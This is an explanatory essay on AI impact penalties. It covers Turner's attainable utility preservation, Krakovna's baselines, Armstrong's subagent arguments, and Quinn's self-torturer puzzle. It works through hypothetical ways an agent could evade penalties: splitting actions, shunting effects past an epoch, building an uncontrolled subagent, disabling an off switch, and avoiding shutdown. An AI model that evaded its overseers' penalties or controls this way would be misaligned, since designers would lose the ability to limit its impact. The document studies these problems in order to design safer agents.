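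When the designer can't write such a reward, Vika proposes restarting the initial baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the outcome would be compared with a world in which the agent took the vase off the belt and then did nothing. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent would still be penalized for the door, because it earns no reward, and so the baseline doesn't restart, until it reaches the shop.

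This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, and each would restart the baseline. An agent rewarded at every step would be back under the stepwise baseline. Any damage already in place at a restart becomes part of the new baseline, so the method still needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects. In the 2021 interview, Krakovna called this kind of partial reset "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer to which baseline is right.

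Another suggestion, from a commenter on Vika's essay, was to compare each possible next state with the current one. Killing a pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because being switched off would count as an enormous change.

The initial baseline also complicates standard training methods, because it depends on how much time has passed since the start, while the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. One of Vika's solutions is to calculate a single penalty at the beginning by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole course of action with a forecast of doing nothing. An agent would gain little from splitting a project under such a penalty, because the comparison covers the whole project. But the designer would need a complete model of the environment that could predict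 the results of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

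## A budget that adds up the impact of every step

In 2018 Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed a way to make splitting a project into smaller steps useless while still penalizing each step separately. His design, attainable utility preservation, adds up the impact of every step and compares the total with a budget. He gave a short proof that splitting can't lower the total. Later versions of the design lack some of the parts that the proof depends on.

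### A budget measured in paperclips

Turner counts any change in an agent's ability to achieve goals as impact. Converting a planet into paperclips uses up energy that could have served other goals, and writing a powerful general-purpose algorithm makes an agent better at almost anything.

For each step in a plan, the agent compares two inaction rollouts, one with the step and one without it, that both run to the end of the plan. The penalty for step $k$ is

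$$P_k = \sum_i w_i \left| V_i(x_k) - V_i(x_{k-1}) \right|$$

where $x_k$ is the situation at the end of the plan if the agent takes the first $k$ steps and then waits. $V_i$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$ from there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every goal is worth 0 once somebody has switched the agent off. In theory the sum covers every goal that a computer program could score, and goals with shorter descriptions get a larger weight $w_i$. The weights keep each step's penalty between 0 and 1. Turner also calculates a penalty for the moment just after the step and uses the larger of the two, which catches gains in ability that fade before the plan ends.

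A penalty of 0.03 means little on its own, so Turner defines a unit. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip, with very little energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The unit $I$ is the penalty for sending that signal. The agent recalculates it at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value it has found so far. It then ranks its plans by

$$u' = u - \sum_k \frac{P_k}{N I}$$

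where $u$ is the task score, between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of units in the budget. The task can't earn more than 1 point, so a plan with a total impact above $N$ units always scores below zero, and doing nothing beats it. A less valuable task gets a smaller allowance. If waiting earns nothing, a plan worth 0.4 can use at most 40% of the budget.

In Turner's worked example, a robot tasked with getting the floor painted stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. $N$ is 1 and $I$ is 0.5. The penalty covers four equally weighted goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket rules out an unpainted floor, so the penalty is 1/4, or 1/2 after scaling, and the plan scores 1/2. Entering the closet rules out a painted floor and being outside, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the score is −1. The robot therefore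 spills the paint and then does nothing.

Turner proves that an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other goal, so every useful action incurs some penalty. But the theorem sets no minimum penalty, and one critic found the result close to trivial because the set of goals includes every computable one.

An agent could raise the unit, and so enlarge its budget, by making paperclips more disruptive to produce. Turner therefore gives a scaled penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The same critic expected this rule to exclude about half of all actions, presumably because a tiny disturbance is as likely to raise the unit as to lower it.

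### Opening a door, crossing a room, sitting down

Turner shows how the penalties fit together with a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down.

| Step | Forecast without the step | Forecast with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Wait for three steps | Open, then wait for two |
| Cross the room | Open, then wait for two | Open, cross, then wait for one |
| Sit down | Open, cross, then wait for one | Open, cross, sit |

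Each forecast in the last column is the starting point for the next row, so no part of the change falls between two comparisons. If the agent did all three things as a single action, the penalty would compare only the first forecast with the last. For any one goal, the triangle inequality gives

$$|V(x_3) - V(x_0)| \le |V(x_1) - V(x_0)| + |V(x_2) - V(x_1)| + |V(x_3) - V(x_2)|$$

The three signed changes on the right add up to the change on the left, so their sizes add up to at least the size of that change. This holds for every goal, and therefore for the weighted total. The same argument applies if any of the three steps is divided further. The total stays the same if every goal's attainable utility moves in one direction throughout, and it rises if any goal's attainable utility goes up and then down.

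Scaling doesn't undo this, because the agent divides by the smallest unit it has ever measured. That divisor can never rise, so the same impact counts at least as much in a later step as in an earlier one.

Suppose the measure has one goal, and an agent raises its attainable utility from 0.50 to 1.00 in ten steps of 0.05. If $N \times I$ is 0.2, each step has a scaled penalty of 0.25. A check that limits each step's penalty to 1 would allow all ten. Under Turner's rule, the penalties add up to 2.5, the same as for a single jump from 0.50 to 1.00 and more than the maximum task reward of 1. Even with that maximum reward, the agent can take at most three of the ten steps and keep a positive score.

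### Keeping a record

An agent that makes a new plan at every step could still exceed the limit on total impact, because each plan counts only the penalties for future actions. Turner describes a button with a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected gain of 0.5. If the agent presses it and gets nothing, pressing again looks just as good as it did the first time, so an unlucky agent could keep pressing indefinitely.

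Turner's remedy is to keep a running total of past impact and subtract it from the score of every plan except doing nothing. After ten failed presses, the total is 1 point, which is the most the task could earn, so the agent has no reason to press again.

The agent clears the record at the end of each epoch, a fixed period that Turner suggests should be far longer than the agent needs for its plans, such as 100 years. An agent that found it worthwhile to take three of the ten steps in every epoch would therefore complete the project in the fourth epoch. It wouldn't plan this, since it never considers actions beyond the current epoch, but the change would still happen. This hardly matters if epochs last a century, but if they last a day, the budget would limit how fast the agent changes the world without limiting the total change.

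The agent also has an incentive to set up a mechanism that holds back the effects of its actions until the epoch ends and they are no longer measured. Turner calls this impact shunting. He couldn't simply make the epoch endless, because the lasting effect of one paperclip, which serves as the unit of impact, would probably shrink to zero over an unlimited wait, and the agent does nothing when the unit is zero. A window that always extended 100 years from the present would avoid the fixed end date, but the agent would judge its plans differently as time passed.

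### How large the budget should be

Turner advises starting with a very small $N$ and raising it until the agent does something useful. As with lowering $\mu$, the first useful setting may already allow a catastrophe.

Turner later proved a condition under which the procedure is safe. Suppose a reasonable plan has an impact of 1 unit and a task score of 0.3, while every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10 units. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once $N$ is above 3.3. A catastrophic plan, which can score at most 1 on the task, can't beat doing nothing until $N$ is above 10. The designer has a threefold margin between these two values and doesn't need a list of possible catastrophes. The designer still has to choose a safe starting value and raise $N$ in small amounts. Turner suggests one paperclip's worth of impact for both the starting value and each increase.

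The running total is essential because a check on each step alone would limit only the size of the largest step. If a catastrophe has 10 units of impact as a single action, the steps that replace it add up to at least 10 units under the 2018 rule, so dividing it doesn't shrink the margin.

### The 2019 formula

For their experiments, Turner and colleagues replaced the budget with a simpler reward:

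$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i$ is the attainable utility after an action for goal $i$ in a finite set of auxiliary goals. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.67 by default. The agent still adds up penalties, because it maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. But the formula has no $N$ and no record of past penalties, so those penalties don't affect the agent's next choice and the button problem returns.

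The formula also doesn't limit the total reward an agent can earn from the task over its lifetime. Turner acknowledged in a later discussion that this version therefore lacks some of the desirable properties of the 2018 one. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, an extra 0.1 points at every step forever is worth 25 points, so an agent would accept a one-off penalty of 2.5 to get it. The experiments couldn't show this because reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run.

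The triangle argument fails here too, because it requires all forecasts to end at the same time and the formula covers only the next step. This short horizon made the impact of disabling an off switch seem 250 times too small. The planning agents corrected that error with extended forecasts, which also make all the forecasts end at the same time again.

Even with such forecasts, the penalty would still be divided by current attainable utility. Turner and colleagues do this so that the penalty doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards, but it has a side effect. The following arithmetic, which is not in their paper, illustrates it with a single auxiliary goal and leaves out $\lambda$.

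| Change in attainable utility | Penalty in one step | Penalty in steps of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows a thousandfold | 999 | About 7.3, over 73 steps |
| Falls to a thousandth | 0.999 | About 6.6, over 66 steps |

In one jump from 1 to 1,000, the penalty is the gain of 999 divided by the starting value of 1. In steps of 10%, the divisor grows with the agent's ability, so each step has a penalty of 0.1 however large the absolute gain becomes. As the steps get smaller, the total penalty approaches 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Splitting a loss into smaller steps, by contrast, increases the total penalty.

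The difference is large enough to change what an agent does. At the default $\lambda$, the penalty for the jump is about 669 points. An agent that earns at most 1 point per step can collect at most 250 in total at the discount used in the experiments, so it would never make the jump. If the same growth takes 73 steps, the total penalty is about 4.9 points before discounting, which the reward from a long-running task could easily exceed.

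The example requires attainable utility to start low, at 0.25 or less if its ceiling is 250. It also requires each opportunity to disappear if the agent waits, because otherwise the attainable utility after waiting would already include most of the gain. Opportunities disappear this way in a series of one-off offers, such as investments that each close within the day.

In the paper's second option, designers divide by the penalty of some mild action. This is closer to the paperclip unit, and it avoids the problem as long as the mild action's penalty doesn't grow with the agent's ability.

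In 2020 Turner and others applied the method to SafeLife, a more complex simulated world in which an agent can destroy patterns of living cells. They used a single auxiliary goal, which the system learned without supervision, and reported that the agent avoided side effects while still doing its task. Damage to cell patterns is a good test of whether the penalty detects harm, but it gives no information about an agent that builds up its ability in small steps.

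### What the running total blocks

A running total also blocks useful projects in which later steps reverse the effects of earlier ones, such as surgery. If the first cut lowers attainable utility by 0.4 and the last stitch restores it, the total is 0.8. With the allowance of 0.2 from the earlier example, the penalty for the operation is 4 points, so the agent never begins.

A milder form of this appeared in one of Turner's 2018 gridworlds, where a dog walks across the agent's route. The agent waited until near the end of its plan to enter the dog's path. Entering earlier would have brought a penalty for what would happen if the agent then stood still.

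The caution is useful because people may switch the agent off at any moment, and an operation that stops after the first cut does real harm. Checking only the final result would allow the surgery without accounting for that risk. Turner left open whether another formula could permit low-impact plans that begin with a high-impact step and still be safe if the agent is suddenly shut down. There may be no general answer, since whether to start the operation depends on how likely an interruption is.

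### How fine is a step?

The triangle inequality prevents an agent from reducing its total penalty by dividing an action into smaller steps, but not by combining several actions into one. One reader of Turner's work imagined an agent that submits its actions three at a time. If the first lowers attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.1 and the third raises it back to 0.5, the bundle has a penalty of zero, while the separate steps would add up to 0.8. Turner replied that impact should be measured along the whole path, and that real actions are probably fine-grained enough for this. The reader accepted that small steps would solve the problem, but still thought it exposed a gap, because a complete safety argument has to account for the size of the steps.

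Very fine steps can instead make the total too large. Turner expects the total to approach a limit as the steps shrink, and it does if attainable utility changes smoothly. But suppose every action, however small, disturbs attainable utility by at least 0.001. The total is then at least 0.1 for a task done in 100 steps and at least 1.0 for the same task done in 1,000, which is five times the allowance of 0.2. One such disturbance, which Turner mentions, is that almost any action slightly changes the chance that people will shut the agent down, and this affects every goal at once.

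Granularity also came up in a dispute about driving, where steering can bring a penalty at every bend. Turner suggested counting the whole drive as one action, the switching-on of a self-driving car. Krakovna called the idea clever but saw several problems with it:

- A single penalty for the drive makes it harder for the agent to learn which part of the drive caused it.
- The comparison is now with a car that never set off, so the agent also incurs penalties for other people's reactions to the car.
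- The designer can't always predict where doing nothing will be dangerous, and so can't always choose the right stretch to treat as one action.

The last problem seems the most serious, because the designer has to know in advance which sequences are safe to judge as a whole, which is much of what the impact measure was supposed to determine.

Turner left open whether the total should depend on granularity. Judging a whole plan at once would remove the dependence, but the agent would no longer evaluate its plans consistently as it carried them out. Small steps also help with an extra test he proposed, intent verification, which gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than waiting would. The test is meant to catch steps that serve only to reduce the measured impact, and the agent could hide such a step inside an action as coarse as "go to the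 shop and buy food".

### A project that pays only at the end

By 2020 Turner was worried about a different evasion. A very capable agent might build a machine that holds its auxiliary abilities constant while its ability to pursue its own goal soars. (Building a second agent for this purpose raises problems of its own.) He therefore dropped the auxiliary goals and penalized the agent for becoming better at its own goal:

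$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(V(s_a) - V(s_\varnothing),\, 0\right)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V$ is now the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, $s_a$ is the state after the action, and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after waiting. The divisor is what the agent loses by waiting one step. Immediate reward doesn't count as a gain in ability, so the agent can collect as much of it as it likes at each step.

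In 2021 a reader asked how such an agent could ever finish anything. An agent that makes paperclips must first move its arm towards the wire. This step brings no reward, but it incurs a penalty because it improves the agent's prospects of making a paperclip. Turner answered that an agent maximises its reward over time, so it can accept an unrewarded first step. He agreed that the penalty might be severe and said this was one reason he was dissatisfied with the formula.

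Suppose a project takes 20 steps, earns 1 point at the end, and is the best thing the agent can do. Each of the first 19 steps brings the payoff one step closer than waiting would, so the agent's gain in ability is worth one step's delay. The penalty divides this gain by the same amount, so with a discount factor close to 1, each of these steps adds a penalty of almost exactly $\lambda$. The last step adds none because nothing remains to be gained. The total penalty is about $19\lambda$, so the agent does the project only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.05. If the designer divides the same work into 200 steps, this limit is about ten times lower.

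The result changes if the agent also has a grander plan that takes 20 steps and earns 1,000 points. Its attainable utility now depends on the grand plan. Steps towards the modest project leave the grand plan exactly as far away as waiting would, so they incur no penalty. The grand plan still incurs a penalty of about $19\lambda$, and the agent prefers the modest project once $\lambda$ is above roughly 50, which is close to what Turner wanted. But at that setting, an agent with only the modest project available would do nothing, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the value of the most ambitious available plan. Steps that serve both projects, such as buying wire, would also incur the full penalty.

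Turner tested the formula in the gridworld with the off switch, where the agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or lower. Krakovna considered this test far from enough and suspected that in general the agent would either do nothing or just pursue its reward, depending on $\lambda$. She also gave an example that no choice of $\lambda$ would fix. An AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape, causing a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, the AI incurs no penalty for it, but it does incur one for reading a biology textbook, because reading the textbook helps it design viruses.

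Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants as many paperclips as possible this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that he couldn't tell whether the ban covered repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours, or finding better steel that reduces defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. In such research, almost every useful step before the cure increases the ability to find it.

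Turner said his intuition was still that the idea could be developed into something useful. By 2021, however, he thought that penalizing gains in the agent's own goal was worse than penalizing the average gain across many goals. He also doubted that any simple formula would distinguish using resources from acquiring them.

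## An agent that builds another agent

The penalties described so far depend on what one agent does. In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could escape such a penalty by building a subagent that does the work while the first agent stands still. The first agent needs to take only one step that looks harmless, and the subagent can then make any number of large changes without adding to the penalty.

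### A robot that must not teleport

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* sets the argument in a gridworld. A robot stands in a long corridor and earns 1 point when it presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters. Any robot that steps into a teleporter can jump to any square from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

To prevent this, the designer adds an attainable-utility penalty with one auxiliary goal, which is to get onto a red button that no path leads to, so only a teleporting robot can reach it. If the robot is $k$ moves from a teleporter, its attainable utility for this goal is $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$, where $\Omega$ is the value of reaching the red button and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, and any step that changes this distance incurs a penalty. It therefore zigzags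 down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without becoming powerful.

If the parts for a second robot are within reach, the first robot can assemble this subagent, switch it on, and do nothing from then on. The subagent then walks into the nearest teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If the first robot has to be at the button too, the subagent can carry it there.

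The table uses illustrative numbers, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\Omega$ at 10 and a penalty weight of 1. The walk takes 20 turns and building the subagent takes 5.

| Plan | Turns until the blue button | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, staying two moves from a teleporter | 20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Use a teleporter | 3 | 1.46 | −0.73 |
| Build a subagent that uses a teleporter | 8 | 0 | 0.43 |

The penalty stops the robot from using a teleporter but not from building a machine that does.

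The subagent's work is free because the stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the first robot's latest action with doing nothing. The robot's latest action was already to do nothing, so the actual state and the baseline are the same state, and no deviation measure can find a difference between them. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a subagent defeats every impact measure under this baseline. (In a world with random events, the two states can differ by chance, so some penalty may remain, but it partly measures the randomness.)

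While the robot builds the subagent, it stays two moves from a teleporter, so its attainable utility doesn't change. Switching the subagent on could change it, if the subagent then helped or obstructed the robot. In a later essay, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong avoids this by having the robot program the subagent to stay idle for two turns and then act freely. The robot could still head for its auxiliary goal unhindered, so activating the subagent incurs no penalty either.

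Turner's triangle argument showed that an agent can't lower its total penalty by dividing its own action into smaller steps, but that total doesn't include the subagent's steps.

### Measures that refer to the agent

The initial inaction baseline is the world in which the first robot never built anything, so it stays the same whatever the robot does later. Whether a subagent still helps depends on what the deviation measure refers to.

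Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it refers to the agent itself. Attainable utility and relative reachability are both indexical, because the first measures how well this agent could achieve a goal and the second measures which states this agent could reach. The coarse variables that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, are non-indexical. The deviation is the same size whether the agent or a subagent changes the air pressure, so the agent gains nothing by delegating.

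Armstrong tests an indexical measure in another gridworld. The robot starts 8 moves from a red button and incurs a penalty only when its ability to get that button pressed rises above the starting level. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. A winding corridor avoids the red button but takes 28 turns. A subagent could take the short corridor in 9 turns, so building one is worthwhile if the construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

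When the subagent walks past the red button, it is one move from pressing it. The penalty stays at zero because it depends only on what the first robot could do, and the first robot is still 8 moves away. If the subagent took orders, the first robot could shout "go south!" and get the red button pressed in one turn, so its attainable utility would jump and the penalty would no longer be zero. The penalty therefore gives the first robot a reason to build a machine it can't control, which seems worse than having no penalty.

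The subagent's one remaining restriction is that it must not press the red button. In this gridworld a press by any robot counts, so if the subagent were heading for the button, the first robot could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. The first robot's attainable utility would therefore rise as the subagent got closer. The original rule was against gaining the ability to press the button, but the subagent may now gain that ability as long as it doesn't use it. In the teleporter world, it could teleport anywhere except onto the red button. The designer cared about that button only as a sign of power, so the remaining rule prevents very little.

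### Which penalties survive

Penalties for losing an ability hold up better. Let $P_A$ be how well the first agent could achieve an auxiliary goal, given how it has programmed the subagent to respond. Let $P_{\text{pair}}$ be how well the two could do if both of them tried. Then

$$P_{\text{pair}} \ge P_A$$

because the pair can always do what the first agent would have done, with the same response from the subagent. A penalty that keeps $P_A$ above some level therefore keeps $P_{\text{pair}}$ above it too. But a penalty that keeps $P_A$ below some level puts no limit on $P_{\text{pair}}$.

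Armstrong illustrates the protection against losses with a subagent that has no legs. The first robot can make the subagent mobile only by giving up its own legs, which would leave the first robot unable to reach the red button. The first robot avoids the penalty only if the subagent will go to the red button on command.

His summary table comes out as follows.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
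|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Neutralized | Not neutralized |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Neutralized | Not neutralized |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |

Relative reachability, in its standard form, belongs in the middle row. Turner's original attainable utility penalty covers both losses and gains. A subagent defeats only the part that covers gains, but that part was supposed to keep the agent from becoming powerful.

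To satisfy both halves, the subagent has to keep the first agent's measured ability constant. If only the subagent can move, and the baseline distance to the red button is 8 moves, it has to stay ready to reach the button in exactly 8 moves on command. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card. In an extreme case, he imagines the first agent locked inside the subagent, which has promised to obey orders that the first agent will never give.

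These gridworlds have a single auxiliary goal. Each additional goal would give the subagent another quantity to hold steady, which is presumably why Armstrong wrote "mostly". He accepts that the constraints multiply, but points out that a capable agent would have far more options than he did when he devised his examples by hand. The subagent only has to make the penalty smaller than it would be for doing the task directly, not reduce it to zero.

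Turner doubted that attainable utility would always weaken into a rule about a list of variables. In the discussion of *Appendix*, he suggested that auxiliary goals defined over every linear function of a camera's pixels were a likely exception. But he agreed that an agent can make its measured power differ from its actual power, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement.

### Krakovna's reply

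In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna replied that the argument should be tested against a baseline with inaction rollouts, since no delayed effects count without them. With rollouts, the impact of activating the subagent is measured by comparing a future in which it does its work with one in which it never starts, so everything it goes on to do can count against the step that activated it.

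This comparison still shows no difference in the teleporter world. Krakovna explained that the auxiliary goal covers only the first robot's own arrival at the red button, and that the subagent never goes there. She concluded that an agent can avoid a penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and that a designer can choose goals to prevent this. One such goal is to reach any state other than the starting one. The world stays in its starting state if the robot does nothing, so a subagent that moves at all achieves the goal, and its creation incurs a penalty.

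Armstrong objected that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he thought nobody could supply. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, which seems right. Armstrong's stronger objection was that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task safely, not just larger than zero. If the safe plan has an impact of 3 and a carefully programmed subagent has an impact of 1, any penalty weight low enough to permit the safe plan also permits the subagent. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters.

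She also pointed out that rollouts give the subagent an advantage, because no further comparisons can add to the penalty once the first agent has switched the subagent on and stopped acting. On the winding road, an agent that builds a driver is penalized once for the whole journey instead of at every bend.

With rollouts, therefore, the subagent's work does not always escape the penalty. In effect, rollouts replace the stepwise baseline with an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent starts. This restores the protection in the top two rows of the table but not in the bottom row.

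Even this much requires the forecasts and the baseline to use the same default action. If the forecasts are based on the first agent following the road, but the baseline is based on it doing nothing, the first agent can program the subagent to behave well only while the first agent follows the road. When the first agent then does nothing, the subagent is free to misbehave, even though it is harmless in the forecasts.

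Armstrong first thought the agent could also send such a signal with a small gesture, like spinning on the spot. A reader noticed that the spin itself would incur the penalty, because the forecast after the spin includes the freed subagent, and Armstrong corrected the essay.

### Paying to lose an option

Armstrong also connected delegation to a more general problem, time-inconsistency. A time-inconsistent agent has different preferences from its future self, so it may accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later.

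In his example, a robot stands 7 moves from a red button and 8 from a blue one. Pressing the blue button is its task, worth $r$, and pressing the red one is an auxiliary goal, worth $p$. Under the stepwise baseline, moving from $n$ squares away from the red button to $m$ squares away incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The direct route to the blue button passes within 3 squares of the red one, while a 46-move detour takes the robot as far as 30 squares away.

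The robot can also disable its southward movement for more than 30 turns. The red button lies to the south, so the robot's attainable utility for pressing it drops almost to zero at once, and the robot incurs one penalty for the loss. It can then walk the direct route without another penalty, since being near the red button no longer makes the button easier to press.

With $\gamma$ at 0.8, $r$ at 5, $p$ at 1 and a block of 40 turns, Armstrong's formulas give these results:

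| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct route | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Take the detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block southward moves, then go direct | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Pressing the red button was never the robot's goal, so it gives up moves that it wouldn't have made. It gives them up because the penalty depends on what the robot could do. An outsider who controlled the block could demand something from the robot in exchange for it. The advantage depends on the numbers, and in this layout the same formulas favour the unblocked direct route once $\gamma$ is much above 0.9.

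The initial inaction baseline can create the same incentive. The robot benefits from guaranteeing that it can never reach the red button in fewer than 7 moves. This incentive comes from using an indexical measure, which calculates the penalty from the agent's available actions. If the measure depends only on the world's state, the penalty works like an ordinary reward, and the agent has no reason to restrict its later choices.

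Building a subagent is a more flexible way to give up options. In the gridworld with two corridors, a robot able to stop itself from turning could walk straight past the red button without a penalty. A subagent with a fixed program has the same limitation from the start, and the first robot keeps its own abilities by staying where it is. An agent with a reason to remove an option from its future self has the same reason to act through a machine that lacks it.

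One commenter thought such restrictions might sometimes be useful, because they could lead an agent to gain narrow rather than general power. That seems plausible for an agent that really restricts itself. It is less reassuring for a subagent, whose program only has to rule out what the auxiliary goals would detect.

### The baseline or the agent

A stepwise baseline without rollouts hides the subagent's work from every measure. Checking each step and keeping a running total would both miss that work, because every penalty is zero while the subagent acts. A better baseline still wouldn't fix the case in the bottom row of the table, where the problem is that the measure counts only the first agent's abilities.

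The obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as well, but that requires defining a subagent. Armstrong asks what would happen if the first robot sent a boulder down the corridor instead. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn towards the red button, but a robot with a fixed program can't choose to turn either, so this doesn't distinguish the robot from the boulder.

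A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a child breaks a vase, which depends partly on the child's age. The commenter expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner called responsibility a "red herring" and thought a simple measure could still work.

Designers could instead measure only the state of the world against the initial inaction baseline. A subagent can't evade that measure by acting in the first agent's place. But the subagent could gather power unnoticed unless the measured variables changed in the process, so designers would have to choose variables that would catch a machine trying to avoid changing them.

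Researchers still build on attainable utility. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an extended version as one of five parts of an agent's utility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is inspired by it but bases the penalty on the judgements of separate overseers, such as smaller models, that evaluate each candidate action. The first agent couldn't avoid this penalty just by holding its own abilities constant. But when it proposed switching on a subagent, the overseers would have to predict what the subagent would do, because the subagent might never submit its own actions to them.

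## The self-torturer, who agrees to each step and regrets the whole

An impact penalty can miss a large change because it measures the wrong thing. Requiring a person to agree to every step can also fail, even though people know what they care about and can refuse. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) describes a man who has a good reason to agree to each step and is never deceived, but ends up wishing he could undo them all.

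### One setting a week

Doctors fit the man with a portable device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. The rules are:

- At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was.
- He may then leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting.
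- Each advance earns him $10,000.
- He may never turn the dial back.

In any given week, he can gain $10,000 and feel no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and the highest ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. If he advances every week, he reaches the top setting after a little over 19 years, with $10 million. The weekly trials let him find out what that setting feels like before he accepts the first payment, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

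Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position. For example, we like to eat but also care about our appearance, as he says in the version of *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) in his collected papers. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also treats the puzzle as an especially clear case of a common situation in which repeating an act does serious harm although no single repetition does.

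### Why the preferences form a circle

Let $k$ stand for living at setting $k$ with the money earned on the way there, and let $\succ$ mean that the self-torturer prefers what is on the left. His preferences are

$$1000 \succ 999 \succ \dots \succ 2 \succ 1 \succ 0 \succ 1000$$

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The self-torturer's preferences break this rule, because the first thousand of them should add up to preferring 1000 to 0, and he prefers 0 to 1000. No scale of value can represent them either. If $V(k)$ is the value of setting $k$, then

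$$V(1000) - V(0) = \sum_{k=0}^{999} \bigl(V(k+1) - V(k)\bigr)$$

Every term on the right has to be positive because he prefers each setting to the one before, but the left side has to be negative.

Quinn believed that, under the standard theory of rational choice, the self-torturer should keep advancing. Voorhoeve and Binmore correct him in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. The theory requires transitive preferences, and the self-torturer's are intransitive, so under it he should reconsider them. This is puzzling because his preferences seem ordinary. Most people prefer more money to less and would not accept years of agony for any sum.

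If the self-torturer follows his preferences at each step, he ends up at the last setting on the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that he would never pick that setting if he had to choose one from the whole dial. They also imagine that he could buy his way back to 0 with everything he had earned. He would then be ready to start again, having gone through 19 years of increasing pain for no money.

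### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable setting before he starts and then stop there. Suppose he picks 25. When he reaches it, he can get another $10,000 by moving to 26, a change he can't feel, and he can still stop there. Under the standard theory, it is irrational for him to turn down something he prefers all things considered, so Quinn has to explain why he should follow his earlier plan over his present preference.

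The philosopher Michael Bratman offered an explanation based on regret. If the self-torturer abandons his plan to stop at 25, he has little reason to expect that he will keep to any later plan, so he can foresee going all the way to 1000 and regretting it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before the end, because the end is plainly unacceptable. If he stops at 26, he has more money than he would have had at 25 and can't feel any difference in pain, so it is hard to call his choice irrational.

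Their reply works only if the person can trust himself to stop. Otherwise Bratman's argument still works, and Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that someone whose only real options are to keep to the plan or go all the way should keep to it. The plan is then a precaution against a known weakness, like keeping no cigarettes in the house, and doesn't show that there is anything wrong with the twenty-sixth step.

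Portmore (2012), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, distinguishes whether advancing best satisfies the self-torturer's preferences from whether he ought to advance, two questions that this debate tends to conflate. Advancing could always best satisfy his preferences and still fail some other condition for being what he ought to do. This leaves room for a duty to stop, but someone still has to specify the other condition.

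### A difference he can't feel

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) look for the mistake in the individual steps. They change the trial period so that the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders, describing each with phrases such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He then counts how often he used each description for each setting. Since he describes 0 and 1000 differently, the frequencies must change between at least two adjacent settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. That is evidence of a difference in pain, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

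Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that the original story contradicts itself. If 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the one before, then 1 is painless, so 2 is painless, and so on up to 1000, which is supposed to be painful. At least one setting must therefore feel different from the one before, but this doesn't require the self-torturer to have unlimited powers of discrimination. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts won't register most small increases in voltage, but one small increase will change its reading from 0 to 1.

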